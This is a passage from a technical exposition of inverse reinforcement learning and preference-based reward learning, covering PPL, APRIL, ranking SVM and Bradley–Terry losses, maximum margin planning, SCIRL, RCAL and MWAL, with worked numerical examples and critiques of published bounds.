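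The features are computed from the robot's log, so the designer doesn't have to supply features such as the distance to a wall. A clustering algorithm groups similar sensor and motor readings into states, and each policy's features are the fractions of time it spends in these states. This makes the feature vector a histogram, much like feature expectations without discounting. The experiments used fewer than 1,000 states. A state that no ranked policy has visited gets a weight of zero.

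In the main test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze using eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so its sensor readings were the same in most places away from the walls. The robot's policy was a small neural network with 121 weights. Over 41 runs, PPL showed the expert an average of 39 policies before reaching the goal. The same search needed 140 when it consulted the expert directly instead of learning weights. In a second test, where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, PPL was about ten times faster than the direct search.

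On a 4 × 4 grid, PPL took 30 steps to find an optimal policy, while a search that only looked for novel behaviour took about 20. PPL's advantage over the direct search also depended on the choice of features. It disappeared when Akrour and colleagues fitted the ranking SVM to the neural network's 121 weights instead of the histograms. A small change to a network can completely change what the robot does, so a linear score on its weights is of little use.

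The count of 39 demonstrations understates the expert's work. A full ranking of 39 policies contains 741 pairs, and even an expert who places each new policy by binary search may need up to 171 comparisons. A direct search only requires comparing each new policy with the best one so far, so the two methods may be closer in the number of comparisons than in the number of demonstrations.

### APRIL and one comparison per round

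Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced this work. The expert now compares each new demonstration only with the best earlier one, which gives one bit of information per round. To make the most of it, APRIL chooses the next policy by considering both possible answers. For each trajectory that a candidate policy produces, it does the following:

1. Add the comparison "new trajectory above the current best" to the ranking SVM and solve it. Call the weights w⁺.
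2. Add the opposite comparison instead and solve again. Call the weights w⁻.
3. Score the new trajectory under w⁺ and the current best under w⁻, and add the two scores, giving more weight to the answer that leaves the wider margin.

The average over a policy's trajectories estimates how good the best demonstration will be after the expert answers. The exact calculation is too slow here, so APRIL uses the margin in place of the probability of an answer. Akrour and colleagues point out that APRIL lacks the exact calculation's near-optimality guarantee.

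Experiments compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's IRL algorithm on two standard problems, averaging over 101 runs with a slack penalty of 100. In the first, the policy sets the dose of a cancer drug over 12 months, trading off tumour size against toxicity. IRL found the optimal policy in its second round, and APRIL matched it after 15 rounds. The second was the mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. IRL needed seven rounds on average, and APRIL again matched it after 15.

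In both problems, IRL started from an expert's demonstration and APRIL started without one, so about 15 answers of "better" or "worse" took the place of a demonstration. That is impressive if such answers are as easy to obtain as the experiments assume. However, no person gave any answers in the PPL or APRIL experiments. A rule computed them from the outcome, for example by preferring the car that reached the top sooner. The rule's answers were always consistent, whereas a person can get tired and contradict themselves. The researchers also had to know the goal exactly to write the rule, and learning a reward is least necessary when the goal is already known.

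### Ratings from people

Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) used human judgements in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* to try to make a computer program a good listener in conversation. Sugiyama (2016) details the method and results in *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*. The data were 1,259 conversations between ten listeners and 37 speakers. Two other people rated each conversation on a seven-point scale, according to how well they would have felt heard.

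Their method turns the ratings into pairs, because the gap between a 3 and a 4 may mean something different from the gap between a 6 and a 7. It then adjusts the reward whenever the reward puts two conversations in the wrong order. Unlike the ranking SVM, it requires no margin, so it stops adjusting the reward for a pair once the order is right, however small the difference in reward. It therefore has no rule for choosing among rewards that order every pair correctly.

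Sugiyama trained on one rater's scores and tested on the other's. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings. The last column covers a separate experiment on conversations that the two raters scored within one point of each other.

| Predictor | All conversations | Raters roughly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise method | 0.200 | 0.363 |
| Reinforcement learning with the ratings as rewards | 0.069 | 0.218 |
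| Maximum entropy IRL on highly rated conversations only | −0.001 | 0.285 |
| The other rater | 0.211 | 0.817 |

On all conversations, the learned reward predicted the second rater's judgements about as well as the first rater did. That accuracy was easy to match, because the raters put only 63% of pairs in the same order, against 50% by chance. On conversations where the raters roughly agreed, the method was still the best of the three but was much less accurate than a human rater. One likely reason is that its reward used only labels for 32 kinds of utterance, such as questions and greetings, and ignored the words. Maximum entropy IRL treats every demonstration as equally good, so it had to discard most of the data, leaving 113 of 700 conversations in the first experiment.

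### Hinge and logistic losses

Write d for the lead of the preferred item, w · (xᵢ − xⱼ). At the ranking SVM's solution, each slack variable equals max(0, 1 − d), which is called the hinge loss. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, list several alternatives. The most important today is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵈ). It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

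σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so minimising it finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

| Lead d | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Probability of the observed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 95% |

The hinge and logistic losses both grow roughly in proportion to how badly a pair is misordered. When the order is right, the hinge loss is zero for any lead of 1 or more, so pairs with larger leads have no effect on the weights, while the logistic loss never reaches zero, so every pair has some effect.

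The difference between the logistic and hinge losses matters most when a judge is inconsistent. Suppose someone compares the same two policies 100 times and prefers the first 73 times. Without a penalty on the length of w, the logistic loss is smallest at a lead of log(73/27), or about 1. If the first policy wins 95 times, that lead rises to about 2.9. The hinge loss is smallest at a lead of exactly 1 in both cases, and for any other majority short of unanimity. Fitting w with the logistic loss can therefore recover how strong a preference is from how often the judge changes their mind, while the hinge loss recovers only which policy usually wins. This works only if stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, and neither loss can recover the strength of a preference when the judge always makes the same choice.

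When some weights put every pair in the right order, the two losses favour nearly the same direction for the weights. Without a penalty on length, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so they grow without limit while their direction converges. For a large lead d, the loss is close to e⁻ᵈ, so the pair with the smallest lead dominates the total. Reducing the total then means widening the smallest lead, which is what a hard-margin SVM does. For the full order C, B, A, the direction approaches that of (1, 2). A reward learned with the logistic loss can therefore have the same bias towards wide margins, even without an explicit margin requirement.

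T-REX, which Brown, Goo, Nagarajan and Niekum published in 2019, applied the logistic loss to ranked demonstrations. It represents the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, and aims to outperform the best demonstration. Developers of language models use the same loss on a much larger scale. A person reads two responses to a prompt and picks one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default for reward models trained on pairwise preferences.

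*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so the bias cancels here too. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a good answer to one prompt should score higher than a good answer to another. Similarly, a judge comparing robot trajectories with different starting states may simply prefer the easier start, and in 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such preferences.

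### Adding a margin to the logistic loss

Recent work on language models uses margins again. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the usual Bradley–Terry loss for treating all pairs alike, whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better. The same criticism applies to the ranking SVM, which sets a target margin of 1 for every pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) starts from the same loss and, as its title indicates, uses margins that vary.

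*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "margin" differently, for a factor of 1, 3 or 10 that multiplies a pair's loss and depends on how far apart the two responses are in quality. Multiplying a pair's loss by 10 has the same effect as including the pair ten times. In a ranking SVM, this corresponds to raising the penalty on slack for that pair, which changes nothing if the solution has no slack. Requiring a larger lead can still change such a solution. In the three-policy example, requiring C to lead B by 3 instead of 1 changes the hard-margin weights from (1, 2) to (1, 4). Maximum margin planning varies the required lead according to how much a policy differs from the demonstration.

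### Whose order is it?

All these methods need somebody to supply the order, and the learned reward inherits that person's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The max-margin search needs no judge because it assumes that the expert's policy is better than all the others. This saves labelling effort, but the assumption is itself a judgement that nobody has checked against the policies in question.

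More judges don't necessarily help. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many people produces a single score that depends on how one samples and combines the answers, not a neutral human preference. As an extreme case, suppose one judge ranks the three policies A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Each order is possible under some linear reward, but two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If we pool all nine comparisons, the differences between feature vectors cancel, and the ranking SVM returns w = 0 whatever the slack penalty. The logistic loss gives the same answer. The learned reward therefore scores all three policies equally, although every judge has clear preferences.

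A judge has one advantage over the assumption that the expert is best, because a judge can rank other behaviour above the expert's. Suppose a judge prefers an even split between B and C to the expert who wastes 40% of the time on A, with μE = (0.3, 0.3), and prefers that expert to always-A. The ranking SVM then gives weights of (2.5, 2.5), and a planner using them stops choosing A. Its policy scores 2.5 per step, compared with 1.5 for both the expert and feature matching.

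### A correct ranking does not guarantee matching

Even a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the learner will perform as well as the best policy in the ranking. Suppose the true weights are (1, 10) and a judge correctly ranks C, B, A, from which the ranking SVM learns the weights (1, 2). The planner then finds a fourth action, D, with features (1, 0.55), which the judge has never seen. The learned reward gives D a score of 2.1 and C a score of 2, so the planner always picks D. Under the true reward, D earns 6.5 per step and C earns 10.

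The max-margin search would correct this error by adding D to the expert's rivals. If the expert always picks C and the rivals are A, B and D, the hard-margin weights are (−0.55, 1), and the planner chooses C again. The guarantee of matching comes from repeating the search, which a ranking SVM fitted once to a fixed list does not do. PPL and APRIL repeat the search, but the expert judges whether the new policy is an improvement, so these methods are designed to find better behaviour rather than to match anyone's feature expectations.

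The weights (−0.55, 1) protect performance but get the reward wrong, because they give feature 1 a negative weight when its true weight is positive. If we also keep the judge's comparison of B with A, the weights become (1, 4.44), which have the right signs and make C the best action. With both kinds of pairs, however, the weight vector no longer points from a mixture of policies to the expert. If the program has no solution, the reason may be that a mixture matches the expert, or that the judge's comparisons conflict with the assumption that the expert is best.

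One can combine ranking with feature matching and keep the guarantee by using the judge's comparisons only to limit which weights are allowed. The minimax argument behind feature matching holds for any closed, bounded and convex set of weights, and each comparison adds a constraint w · (μᵢ − μⱼ) ≥ 0, which keeps the set convex. The algorithm then searches for a mixture of policies that does nearly as well as the expert under every reward that agrees with the judge. This is easier than matching every feature, and the guarantee covers the true reward as long as the judge made no mistakes.

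## Maximum margin planning: a margin that grows with the error

The ranking SVM and the max-margin search require the preferred behaviour to score higher than every alternative by the same margin, whether the alternative is a crash or a slightly late lane change. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) introduced a method, MMP, in which the required margin grows with how badly the alternative departs from the demonstration. MMP learns a reward from example paths on one or more maps, and an ordinary planner then uses this reward to imitate the demonstrator on new maps.

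The idea comes from structured prediction, where a program predicts an object whose parts constrain each other. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell give paths as an example in *Learning to Search*. Predicting separately whether each location lies on the best path is very unlikely to work, because the locations have to connect. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller extended the SVM's wide margin to such problems in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003). MMP applies this approach to planning by treating each whole policy as one possible answer.

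### The program and its slack

Each training example i consists of an MDP without reward (the map), a demonstration with feature expectations μEᵢ, and a loss ℓᵢ(s,a) ≥ 0 for taking action a in state s. The loss of a policy adds these up over its occupancy measure x:

Lᵢ(π) = Σ ℓᵢ(s,a) x(s,a).

A natural loss for paths is the number of states the planner visits that the demonstrator didn't. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count so that near misses cost less. MMP then solves

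minimise ½‖w‖² + (c/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w · μEᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ w · μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every map i and every policy π on it,

where n is the number of maps and c is the price of slack. Each demonstration has a single slack variable, whereas the ranking SVM has one for each pair.

Suppose the expert in the three-policy example always picks C, and that A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 2. Without slack, the constraints are w₂ ≥ 1 and w₂ − w₁ ≥ 2, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies them is (−1, 1).

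| Loss of A | Loss of B | Weights w | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (−1, 1) | 0, −1, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 2) | 0, 0, 2 |

The demonstration is the same in all three rows, so the negative weight in the second row comes from the designer's opinion that B is a worse mistake than A. If the expert's true weights are (1, 10), B is better than A, and the loss has caused the learner to rank them in the wrong order.

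Scaling the margin with the error may still improve predictions. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) tested this on handwritten words in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, with 600 training examples and 5,500 test examples. Training with the scaled margin led to noticeably fewer test errors than training with a fixed margin of 1 or no margin. This is good evidence for the principle, although reading words is a different task from planning paths.

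### One inequality per state and action

As written, the program has a constraint for every policy. But if the constraint holds for the policy with the largest right-hand side, it holds for all of them, so it is enough that

w · μEᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ max over π of [w · μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π)].

Both terms in the brackets are sums over the occupancy measure. The maximum is therefore the best value in an ordinary MDP whose reward is w · φ(s,a) + ℓᵢ(s,a). Finding it is a linear program over occupancy measures, whose dual is

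minimise Σₛ p₀(s) v(s)

subject to v(s) ≥ w · φ(s,a) + ℓᵢ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the last sum runs over the next states s′. At every state, any v that satisfies these inequalities is at least the best value achievable from that state, and the smallest such v equals it.

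Replacing the maximum with a minimum removes the long list of policies. For a maximum to be at most w · μEᵢ + ξᵢ, every policy has to be. For a minimum, a single v is enough. The solver can therefore treat v as extra unknowns and require only the inequalities above and

w · μEᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ Σₛ p₀(s) v(s).

On Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells with four actions, this takes 65,537 constraints instead of about 10^9864. In the three-policy example, after rescaling, the constraints are v ≥ 1, v ≥ w₁ + 2, v ≥ w₂ and w₂ ≥ v. Eliminating v gives the same constraints as before, w₂ ≥ 1 and w₂ − w₁ ≥ 2.

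### Loss-augmented planning

This quadratic program is at least as hard as the linear program for a single MDP. Specialised planners such as A*, which finds cheapest paths, are often much faster, so Ratliff and colleagues rewrote the problem to use them. At the solution, each slack variable is as small as its constraint allows. Substituting that value and dividing by c, with λ = 1/c, gives the hinge-loss form

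J(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ { max over π of [w · μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w · μEᵢ }.

This function is convex, but it has kinks where two policies tie for the maximum. At a kink there is no single gradient, so the method uses a subgradient, the slope of any plane that touches J from below. For a maximum of linear functions, the slope of whichever function is currently largest will do. If π*ᵢ is the policy that attains the maximum on map i, a subgradient is

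g = (1/n) Σᵢ [μᵢ(π*ᵢ) − μEᵢ] + λw.

Each round then has three steps:

1. On every map, add the loss to the current reward and plan the best policy π*ᵢ.
2. Compute g.
3. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.

Step 1, called loss-augmented planning, adds each policy's loss to its score, so the demonstration has to beat every other policy by at least that policy's loss. In the three-policy example with losses of 1 and 2, the search starts from w = (0, 0), where the augmented scores of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0. The planner picks B, g is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), and a step of size 1 gives w = (−1, 1). All three augmented scores are now 1, so the demonstration is tied with the other two policies.

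Lowering J also lowers an upper bound on the planner's loss. Let π̂ be the best policy under w without the added loss. It scores at least as high as the demonstration, so the term in curly brackets is at least w · μᵢ(π̂) + Lᵢ(π̂) − w · μEᵢ ≥ Lᵢ(π̂). The hinge loss on a training map is therefore at least the loss of the path the planner will take there.

Roboticists still use this kind of update. *TravSUITE* (2026), an off-road driving system, updates its cost map using the difference between the places the expert visited and those on the planned path, although its objective comes from maximum entropy IRL.

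### Why the minimum need not match the expert

Apart from λw, the subgradient is the gap that feature matching tries to close. With one map, setting the subgradient to zero gives

μE − μ* = λw,

where μ* belongs to some mixture of the policies that tie for the best augmented score. The regularisation term therefore leaves a gap of length λ‖w‖. In the example with λ = 0.1, the weights are (−1, 1) and the mixture picks B 10% of the time and C 90%, which puts it 0.14 from the expert.

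After training, however, the planner drops the added loss, so the robot always picks C instead of running that mixture. C matches the expert exactly. Conversely, the planner can fail to match the expert. If the expert divides time equally between B and C, and only A has a loss, the hard-margin weights are (1, 1), and a planner may always pick B, which has zero loss but doesn't match the expert. With several maps, the condition applies only to the average gap, so too much of a feature on one map can cancel too little on another.

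### Convergence and regret

With a small constant step size, the subgradient method converges at a linear rate, but it is only guaranteed to reach a region around the minimum. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the method converges to the minimum itself, but more slowly.

The same update works online, where the robot plans a path on each new map and then sees the correct one. Suppose that some w* meets every margin constraint without slack. With a suitable λ, the total loss over n maps is then at most

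2‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)),

so the average loss per map tends to zero. (Both papers print the bound without the 2, but substituting their λ into the line before it gives this factor.) The 2007 paper drops the assumption of a perfect w* by adding the total hinge loss of w* to the bound. It also bounds the expected loss on new maps drawn from the same distribution, provided that the learner uses the average of its weights over all rounds.

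Ratliff and colleagues say that the regret does not depend on the size of the policy. This is too strong, because the theorem assumes that each state's feature vector has norm at most 1, while the subgradient adds up features along a whole path. Suppose the correct path has feature 1 at each of 100 steps, and the only other path has feature −1 and a loss of 1 at each step. Then w* = 0.5 meets the constraints and the bound for one map is 1, but a learner that starts from w = 0 may pick the wrong path and incur a loss of 100. The bound requires a limit on the norm of the features summed over the whole path, so longer paths make it weaker.

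### Satellite and laser maps

The experiments used grid maps, with moves to the eight neighbouring cells and A* as the planner. In the first experiment, Ratliff and colleagues derived the features from one overhead satellite image, which they sorted into five colour classes and smoothed to show what was nearby. They drew one example path along a road and another through trees for concealment. On a separate part of the map, the planner trained on the first path kept to the road, and the one trained on the second kept to the trees.

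The second experiment used laser readings from a helicopter flight, with features such as elevation, reflectance and local shape. On ground held out from training, the learned path often matched the teacher's. When it didn't, it still preferred roads and avoided buildings and grass. Ratliff and colleagues compared MMP with two alternatives:

- A classifier predicted the next move from the same features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would make 20 correct moves in a row only 4% of the time.
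- A trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost by hand, and a regression turned these labels into a cost map. The trainer knew how the planner worked, could retrain after seeing the results, and had already seen MMP's cost maps. The resulting map looked right, but the paths were significantly worse than MMP's.

The second comparison is more telling because the trainer had more information than MMP and still did worse. A cost map can look sensible even when the ratios between its costs are wrong, and those ratios determine the lowest-cost path. However, the evidence is limited to one trainer and one data set, and the score was the same kind of loss that MMP minimises.

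### The objection to feature matching

Ratliff and colleagues object that feature matching assumes an expert who acts nearly optimally in a single MDP and whose feature expectations the learner can nearly match. MMP is meant only to reproduce behaviour, and it learns from many maps with different starts and goals. *Learning to Search* calls matching "over-constrained" because on real problems almost no optimal policy has the demonstrated feature counts. It adds that the mixtures of policies that do have them can behave very differently from one another.

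This is partly right. A mixture is a list of policies for one map, so it doesn't help on the next map, while a reward on shared features does. A person also doesn't act in the robot's simplified model, so the demonstrated μE may lie outside the polytope. But matching doesn't need a near-optimal expert, since it works even for the expert who wastes 40% of the time on A.

MMP has more trouble with this expert. Gammelli and colleagues count it as an advantage of MMP that slack can produce an informative, nonzero reward when the expert is suboptimal. But here, with μE = (0.3, 0.3) and a large penalty on slack, the learned weights depend entirely on the required margins. Margins of 2 for A and 1 for B and C give weights of (1, 1). Margins of 1 for A and 2 for B and C give weights of (−1, −1), and the planner spends all its time on A. Equal margins give zero weights. In each case the learned scores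 are the designer's margins with the sign reversed, up to a constant.

MMP gains flexibility but loses the guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as the expert under every linear reward of limited size. It controls only the loss that the designer chose. A path that leaves the demonstration for one cell has a loss of 1 whether that cell is a grass verge or the edge of a cliff, unless the designer knew to give the cliff a higher loss.

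One choice of loss does limit how far a policy's value can fall below the expert's. Suppose the expert is deterministic and, in every state, any action that differs from the expert's has a loss of 1. The shortfall is then at most L(π) times the largest drop in value from a single wrong action. But for state rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that drop can be as large as 198, while values only range from −100 to 100. Like the action margin, this loss depends on what the expert would do in unvisited states.

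Losing the guarantee doesn't necessarily mean worse matching in practice. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. For a law-abiding driver, the feature expectations of MMP's policy were 0.111 from the expert's, compared with 0.202 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 0.220 for a random baseline. Neither method drove well, with average speeds close to 1 against the expert's 2.4.

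A much larger test went against MMP. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned from the trips of Google Maps users and counted how often the recommended route matched the traveller's exactly. These are the results for linear rewards in nine metropolitan areas:

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
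| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| MMP, trained by gradient steps | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2% | 49.1% |

For cars, MMP did no better than hand-tuned penalties. Barnes and colleagues say it is not robust to real-world noise. Maximum entropy IRL gives every route a probability that rises with its reward, so a traveller who takes the second-best route is only mildly surprising. MMP instead compares the traveller's route with a single planned route and requires a margin between them.

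*Learning to Search* describes one way noise in demonstrations does harm. If a demonstrator crosses a uniform field of grass in 11 cells when 10 would do, the planner still takes 10 under any positive cost. Each round of training therefore lowers the cost of grass, and the planner may then cut across grass that other demonstrators avoided. Dividing each path's visit counts by their overall size removes this tendency to lower the cost.

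### SCIRL: margins between actions

MMP has to solve a planning problem on every map in every round. Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, avoided this in 2012 by comparing actions instead of whole policies. Let μE(s,a) be the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards. Their algorithm, SCIRL, minimises

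(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ { maxₐ [w · μE(sᵢ,a) + L(sᵢ,a)] − w · μE(sᵢ,aᵢ) },

where aᵢ is the expert's action in the i-th of N demonstrated states, and L is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. This is MMP's objective with actions in place of policies. The gaps it widens are the action margins that Ng and Russell added up and that Komanduru and Honorio later put into an SVM. SCIRL has to evaluate only the expert's policy, which is much easier than repeatedly finding the best policy for a new reward.

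Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward. Averaged over the states the expert visits, the expert's value falls short of the optimum by at most

C_f/(1−γ) · [ε_Q + 2γ Rmax ε_c/(1−γ)].

Here ε_c is the share of states in which the classifier picks the wrong action, ε_Q measures the error in the estimated values, and Rmax is the largest absolute reward. The factor C_f is at least 1 and grows if other policies can reach states that the expert rarely visits. Even with C_f = 1, perfect value estimates, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, a 5% classification error rate gives a bound of 9, while the largest possible difference between two values is 20. The theorem does not cover the learner's performance under the expert's true reward.

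Demonstrations show what follows the expert's actions but not what follows other actions. If no other data are available, SCIRL treats a wrong action as delaying the expert's by one step, so μE(s,a) = γμE(s,aE), where aE is the expert's action. The margin constraint then becomes (1−γ) w · μE(s,aE) ≥ 1, which only requires the demonstrated states to have high value. A feature that equals 1 everywhere would satisfy this by itself, but the resulting reward would give the learner no reason to prefer one action over another.

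The shortcut worked on a three-lane highway simulator with 729 features, each standing for one combination of positions and speed. Each experiment ran 50 times. After about 100 demonstrated steps, SCIRL did as well as Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which had the exact model and 70 rounds, and both came close to the expert. SCIRL was also about 100 times faster. A plain classifier trained on 400 steps did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten. However, the test needed a planner with the model to turn SCIRL's reward into a policy, an advantage the plain classifier didn't have.

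### RCAL: a reward used only as a penalty

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, removed that last planning step as well. Their algorithm, RCAL, learns a score q(s,a) for every action and always takes the action with the highest score. It trains the scores with the same large-margin loss as a classifier, plus a penalty proportional to the average of

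|q(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′,a′)|

over recorded steps from s to s′. If q gave the optimal values for some reward, and the next state were certain, the quantity inside the bars would be the reward for that step. The penalty therefore favours scores that would make sense under a reward that is zero almost everywhere. RCAL builds q from 30 decision trees, so the designer doesn't need to choose features, but its objective isn't convex and the search may stop at a local minimum.

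Piot and colleagues tested RCAL on the same highway and on 100 random MDPs with up to 100,000 states. With expert data alone, RCAL did somewhat better than the same classifier without the penalty. SCIRL did badly because the planner failed to converge on this small data set. Adding 100 random ten-step trajectories fixed this problem on the highway, where SCIRL then did about as well as RCAL. Both did much better there than the plain classifier. On the random MDPs, RCAL was still clearly the best.

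The random MDPs suited RCAL because its penalty assumes that the reward is zero in most states, and the true reward was zero in nine tenths of them. Piot and colleagues evaluated only the policies, so the results don't show whether the rewards implied by q resembled the true ones.

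## The game-theoretic view of Syed and Schapire

Syed and Schapire objected that feature matching copies a bad expert as closely as a good one. Their method guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the expert, but doesn't limit how much better it can do. This requires the designer to know whether more of each feature is good or bad.

### The game

The apprentice picks a mixed policy ψ, and an adversary picks the reward weights w, which can't be negative and must sum to 1. The apprentice then receives

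w · μ(ψ) − w · μE,

which is the value it gains over the expert. The adversary loses the same amount, so this is a zero-sum game. The adversary is a device for handling an unknown reward, since a policy that does well against the worst weights does at least as well against the true ones. The most that the apprentice can guarantee itself is the value of the game,

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μE].

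The payoff is a weighted average of the gains on the features, so the adversary can minimize it by putting all the weight on the feature with the smallest gain. Therefore, v* is the largest gain the apprentice can guarantee on every feature at once.

In the three-policy example, let the expert's rescaled feature expectations be (0.2, 0.3). The gains over this expert are:

| | Always A | Always B | Always C |
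|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Feature 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Each policy does worse than the expert on at least one feature, but a mixture need not. If the apprentice picks B with probability p and C otherwise, it gains p − 0.2 on feature 1 and 0.7 − p on feature 2. The smaller gain is largest when both equal 0.25, at p = 0.45. The apprentice then has feature expectations (0.45, 0.55) and beats the expert by 0.25 under every allowed reward. With feature matching, it would reproduce the expert's (0.2, 0.3) and pick A half the time.

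The apprentice seems to be at a disadvantage because it commits first. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, however, the order makes no difference:

v* = min over w of max over ψ of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μE].

Here the adversary commits to a reward and the apprentice replies with the best policy for it. That policy scores at least as much as the expert's, so v* can't be negative. This holds even if the expert acts at random and Syed and Schapire's apprentice mixes only deterministic policies, because every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. The argument can fail when a noisy estimate of μE lies outside the polytope. For example, with an estimate of (0.6, 0.6), the best guaranteed gain is −0.1.

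### Features of unknown sign

If the designer doesn't know the signs, Syed and Schapire suggest adding a negated copy of each feature, plus a feature that is always zero to absorb unused weight. A weight on a negated copy acts as a negative weight on the original feature. The adversary can therefore choose any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, as in Abbeel and Ng's theory.

In the example, a gain on feature 1 is now an equal loss on its negated copy. The smallest gain is at best zero, and the apprentice achieves this only at (0.2, 0.3), by using A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. So the value of the game has fallen to zero, and the apprentice matches the expert again. Syed (2010) proved in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that the apprentice must match the expert on any individual feature that appears together with its negation.

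Suppose the designer is unsure only about feature 1 and negates only that feature. The apprentice must then choose B 20% of the time, but can choose C from 30% to 80% of the time. Choosing C more often doesn't raise the guaranteed payoff, because the adversary can put all its weight on feature 1, where the gain is zero. All these policies solve the game, even though (0.2, 0.8) is the best.

The apprentice also matches the expert's feature expectations when some of the features always add up to the same number. A gain over the expert on one of these features then means a loss on another, so at the solution all these gains are zero. Lane indicators have this property because a car is always in exactly one lane or off the road, and so does a set with one feature per state–action pair. With a single feature, however, the apprentice knows the reward and solves an ordinary MDP.

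### MWAL, line by line

The table of gains has a column for every deterministic policy, which is usually far too many for a standard solver. Freund and Schapire had developed an algorithm for games with very large tables, and Syed and Schapire adapted it. The result, MWAL, uses the same planning and feature-expectation steps as Abbeel and Ng's loop:

1. Choose a number of rounds T and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is below 1.
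2. Give each feature i a weight W(i) = 1.
3. Divide the weights by their sum to get w.
4. Find the best policy π for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute μ(π) and turn the gain on each feature into a score between 0 and 1, x(i) = [(1−γ)(μᵢ(π) − μE,ᵢ) + 2]/4.
6. Multiply each W(i) by β raised to the power x(i).
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there are T policies, and return the mixture that picks each with probability 1/T.

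The constants in step 5 allow for features between −1 and 1, whose rescaled gains lie between −2 and 2. Step 6 shrinks a feature's weight most when the policy did well on it. The other features then have a larger share of the weight, so the next policy tends to improve on them.

In the example, B and C tie in round 1. If the planner picks B, the scores are 0.7 and 0.425, so feature 2 gets more weight and the planner picks C in round 2. After 20 rounds the planner has picked B nine times and C eleven times, which gives exactly (0.45, 0.55). The method finds the mixing probabilities without a quadratic program.

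### The guarantee

Syed and Schapire's theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(πE) + v* − ε,

provided that

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) and m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where m is the number of demonstrated trajectories. To get ε′, subtract the other sources of error from ε and divide by three. These sources are the planner's error, twice the error in the computed feature expectations, twice the error from cutting trajectories short, and 2/(1−γ) times the largest error of the linear reward in any state.

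The bound on T comes from following the total weight, which starts at k. For x between 0 and 1, βˣ is at most 1 − (1−β)x, so each round multiplies the total by at most 1 − (1−β) w · x. The total is also at least the weight of any single feature i, which is β raised to the sum of that feature's scores. Taking logarithms, rearranging and inserting the chosen β gives, for every i,

average of w · x ≤ average of x(i) + √(2 ln k / T) + (ln k)/T.

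The planner responds optimally to the weights in every round, so the left side is at least the game's value, scaled as in step 5. The mixture's gain on its worst feature therefore falls short of v* by at most the last two terms, multiplied by 4/(1−γ) to undo the scaling. Syed's proof multiplies by only 1/(1−γ), so the 9/2 in the theorem seems too small by a factor of 16. This doesn't affect how T grows with k.

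### Why ln k instead of k ln k

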